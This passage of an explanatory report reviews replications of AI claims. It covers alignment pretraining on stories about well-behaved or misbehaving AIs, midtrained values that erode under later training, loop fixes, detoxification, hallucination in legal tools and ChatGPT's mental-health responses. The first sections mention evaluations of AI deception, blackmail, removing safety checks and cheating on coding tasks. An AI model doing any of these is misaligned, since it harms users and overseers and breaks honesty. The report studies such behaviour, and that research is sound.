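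The effect mostly disappeared on other tests. OpenAI ran seven in a chat format, on topics including deception, blackmail and removing safety checks. The copies trained on good and bad documents had similar scores on five of them. The copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a set of difficult trade-offs about human well-being. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly on tests where the model works as an agent, including coding tasks it can pass only by cheating.

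The copy trained on bad documents was the most informative part of the experiment, because without it the good documents would have looked modestly successful. On every chat test, the copy trained on good documents scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. But the bad documents helped about as much, so the good behavior in the stories can't have been the reason. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made AI alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

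The original experiment gives a hint of this too. After the assistant training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, but more often than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. So part of the fall from 34% to 9% may have come from training on documents about AI behavior, whether that behavior was good or bad.

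The two experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| When the model read the documents | Throughout its basic training | After its basic training |
| Amount of text | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Example answers and preferred responses, some about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning, with nothing about safety |
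| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |

The late timing probably isn't the main reason for the weaker result. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with 500 million tokens of documents added only in the last 1% of basic training. After assistant training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on documents throughout. A larger model may need more text, though, which OpenAI lists as a possible explanation.

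The later training is a more likely cause. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test of how well this kind of lesson lasts. They first trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI clerks who assign trading voyages to crews according to a fairness charter, even when another crew is cheaper. Then they trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the two conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time.

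The researchers then changed 164 (2%) of the examples to favor the cheapest crew, and the share fell to 13%. When asked about the charter in conversation, this model still endorsed it about as often as before. In a separate experiment with a model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents made a difference of 34% after training on examples but only 8% after reinforcement learning.

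Baines and colleagues invented their own setting, so they didn't retest the 80% reduction, and they mostly trained each version only once. But their results make it plausible that OpenAI's reasoning training removed much of the effect. The effects of training on other documents may last longer, since Anthropic found that the benefits of training on Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

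Developers can reasonably expect the stories to change how a model answers questions much like those in the stories, but there is little reason yet to expect an 80% drop in misbehavior from a fully trained reasoning model doing real tasks.

### Antidoom on a larger model

The loop rates jiguack published for Qwen3.5-9B come from a corrected report. The developer switched to the 153 clean problems and withdrew two claims in August 2026, after finding that most of the original test problems had supplied training data.

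The headline rise in accuracy from the first report was almost the same on the clean problems. The report also warned that the training was useless or harmful when the model had a larger memory allowance. That warning did not hold on the clean problems, where the training improved accuracy by 11.1 points at both allowances in question. A reader who trusted the warning could have avoided the training in cases where it helped.

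jiguack had also blamed the loops on software that compresses the model's working memory. An uncompressed copy looped exactly as often, on 48.4% of problems, so the loops came from the model itself.

The most useful addition was a comparison with a repetition penalty, which requires no training. With answers capped at about 8,000 tokens, the results on the 153 problems were:

| | Loops | Correct answers |
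|---|---|---|
| No fix | 48.4% | 54% to 56% |
| Antidoom training, short single run | 26.8% | 68.0% |
| Antidoom training, three stages | 19.6% | 68.0% |
| Repetition penalty alone | 12.4% | 63.4% |
| Training and penalty together | 7.2% | 69.9% |

(The range in the top row covers the compressed and uncompressed versions. The run with the penalty alone used the uncompressed one.)

The penalty, a free setting that discourages a model from repeating a number it has already written, reduced loops by 74%, compared with 45% to 60% for the training. But the training did better on correct answers. It fixed 26 problems and broke 5, while the penalty fixed 21 and broke 10. According to jiguack, the penalty can stop the model from stating its conclusion, which makes sense if the conclusion repeats an earlier number.

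Liquid AI calls the penalty a "band-aid solution" that can degrade performance. On these problems, though, the penalty raised accuracy by about 8 points, so it is worth trying first. The training still helps when combined with the penalty. Together they solved 16 problems that the penalty alone got wrong and failed only 3 that it got right. With a cap of about 32,000 tokens, adding the penalty to the trained model cut its loops from 34.0% to 16.3% without a significant change in accuracy.

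With another setting, the model can still loop, but when it runs out of room to reason, the software writes the opening of a final answer and the model fills in the value. On 49 competition problems, this raised the untrained model's score from 27 to 35 correct answers, and no correct answers became wrong. A developer who cares more about answers than loops might get much of the benefit this way.

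None of this directly tests Liquid AI's own figures. The nearest of those is the drop from 22.9% to 1% on Qwen3.5-4B, a 96% reduction. If Liquid AI had tested 200 completions per version, comparing that drop with jiguack's 60% would give a z of about 3, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. But there are plenty of others:

- jiguack used a larger model, in a version compressed to save memory.
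- The training set had 5,361 examples, whereas Liquid AI collected 20,000 for its own model.
- The test contained only math problems, while Liquid AI's prompts were more varied.
- Chance in training matters too. Two runs with identical settings and the same seed scored 66% and 72% on a 100-problem test.

A direct test would run Liquid AI's published code on Qwen3.5-4B with the same prompts and greedy sampling. Lazaridis and colleagues came closer to this when they successfully reran the training on that model, as described earlier. Their rerun and jiguack's results together are decent evidence that the method works on models Liquid AI didn't build.

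### A detoxification method that held up

DExperts, a method from 2021, makes a language model less toxic without retraining it. It uses two helper models: an "expert" trained on civil comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step, it adjusts the main model's probability for every possible next token:

New probability ∝ main model's probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^α

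The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the anti-expert assigns a token ten times the probability that the expert does, setting α to 1.5 multiplies the token's weight by 0.1^1.5, or about 0.03. Tokens keep their weight if both models assign them the same probability.

Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, retested the method using the original helper models with GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019. The model continued sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection taken from web pages. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation, and anything at 0.5 or above counted as toxic. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero.

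If none of 1,000 continuations is toxic, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would be a 93% reduction. That would still support the original claim that the method suppresses the kind of toxicity this test measures.

However, the helper models and the test may miss the same failures, because the helpers were trained on a dataset of comments from Jigsaw, which also built the classifier that scored the results.

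Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of prejudiced statements that contain no slurs or swearing and may, for example, present a stereotype as fact. With DExperts, 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. The researchers attribute this to the anti-expert, which was trained mainly on openly abusive comments. That is plausible, because a polite sentence containing a stereotype uses words that would be ordinary for both helpers.

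The replication paper describes the rise from zero to 1.5% as brittleness, but it gives no toxicity rate for the unmodified model on ToxiGen. If that rate was 15%, DExperts achieved a 90% reduction there, but if it was 1.5%, DExperts had no effect. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more opportunity to produce toxic text. Perspective may also miss subtle prejudice, so the true rate could be higher than 1.5%.

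The replication confirmed the reduction, but it also found that running three models instead of one increased the time per continuation from about 0.2 seconds to 2 seconds. A company that needs quick replies might therefore still choose another method.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Outsiders sometimes make the first proper measurement, as they did with the "hallucination-free" legal research tools mentioned near the start. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents it has been given. A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that this design reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

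For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries. They registered the queries and their method before testing so that they couldn't adjust either to suit the results. They checked the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

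With about 200 queries, the 95% interval for the 17% hallucination rate runs from roughly 12% to 23%. The claim of no hallucinations is false, since a single confirmed one disproves it regardless of how the queries were chosen. But the percentages don't show how often a working lawyer would encounter a hallucination, because the queries were partly designed to expose weaknesses and some contained false assumptions.

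The tools did hallucinate less often than a general chatbot. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same queries. Lexis+ AI hallucinated 60% less often than GPT-4, and Westlaw's tool 23% less often. The vendor of Lexis+ AI could therefore have defended a claim of "60% fewer hallucinations than GPT-4."

Those tests took place in May 2024, so they provide little evidence about current products. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the range of 17% to 33%. More recent tests differ too much from the original ones to update their results directly.

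Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 legal research questions to three legal tools and ChatGPT. LLRX reports that the legal tools were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, ChatGPT 80% and a group of lawyers 69%. The legal tools had lost most of their advantage in this test, where ChatGPT could search the web and so also had a form of retrieval. But the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

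Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested the leading vendors' tools on a different task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. Many of its apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the official answers, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The researchers didn't make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so those scores may be too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters of input, so it got less background than the others.

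The definition of a hallucination can affect the reported rate as much as the choice of product does. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. For one system using GPT-5, the figure on data protection questions was 36.2%, but counting only contradicted claims reduced it to 5.3%. A vendor could therefore report an 85% reduction for the same answers from the same system by changing the definition.

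### Later measurements of ChatGPT's mental health responses

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that poor responses to users in distress had fallen by 65% to 80%. This claim is harder to check because the figures come from private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

OpenAI's own later measurements are mixed. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on the hard mental health test but slightly better with real users, and GPT-5.4 Thinking encouraged emotional reliance more often than its predecessor.

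These results don't contradict the October claim, because they concern newer models, and GPT-5.4 Thinking belongs to a separate line of reasoning models. But they show that an improvement in one version may not last into the next. Someone deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT today should look for results on the current model, even if the 65% figure was right.

An outside team could also test the claim by having clinicians write new conversations, collecting replies from the August and October versions, and asking other clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which version produced each one. This would change both the test and the detector while keeping the models the same, but it would be possible only while OpenAI gave researchers access to the old versions.
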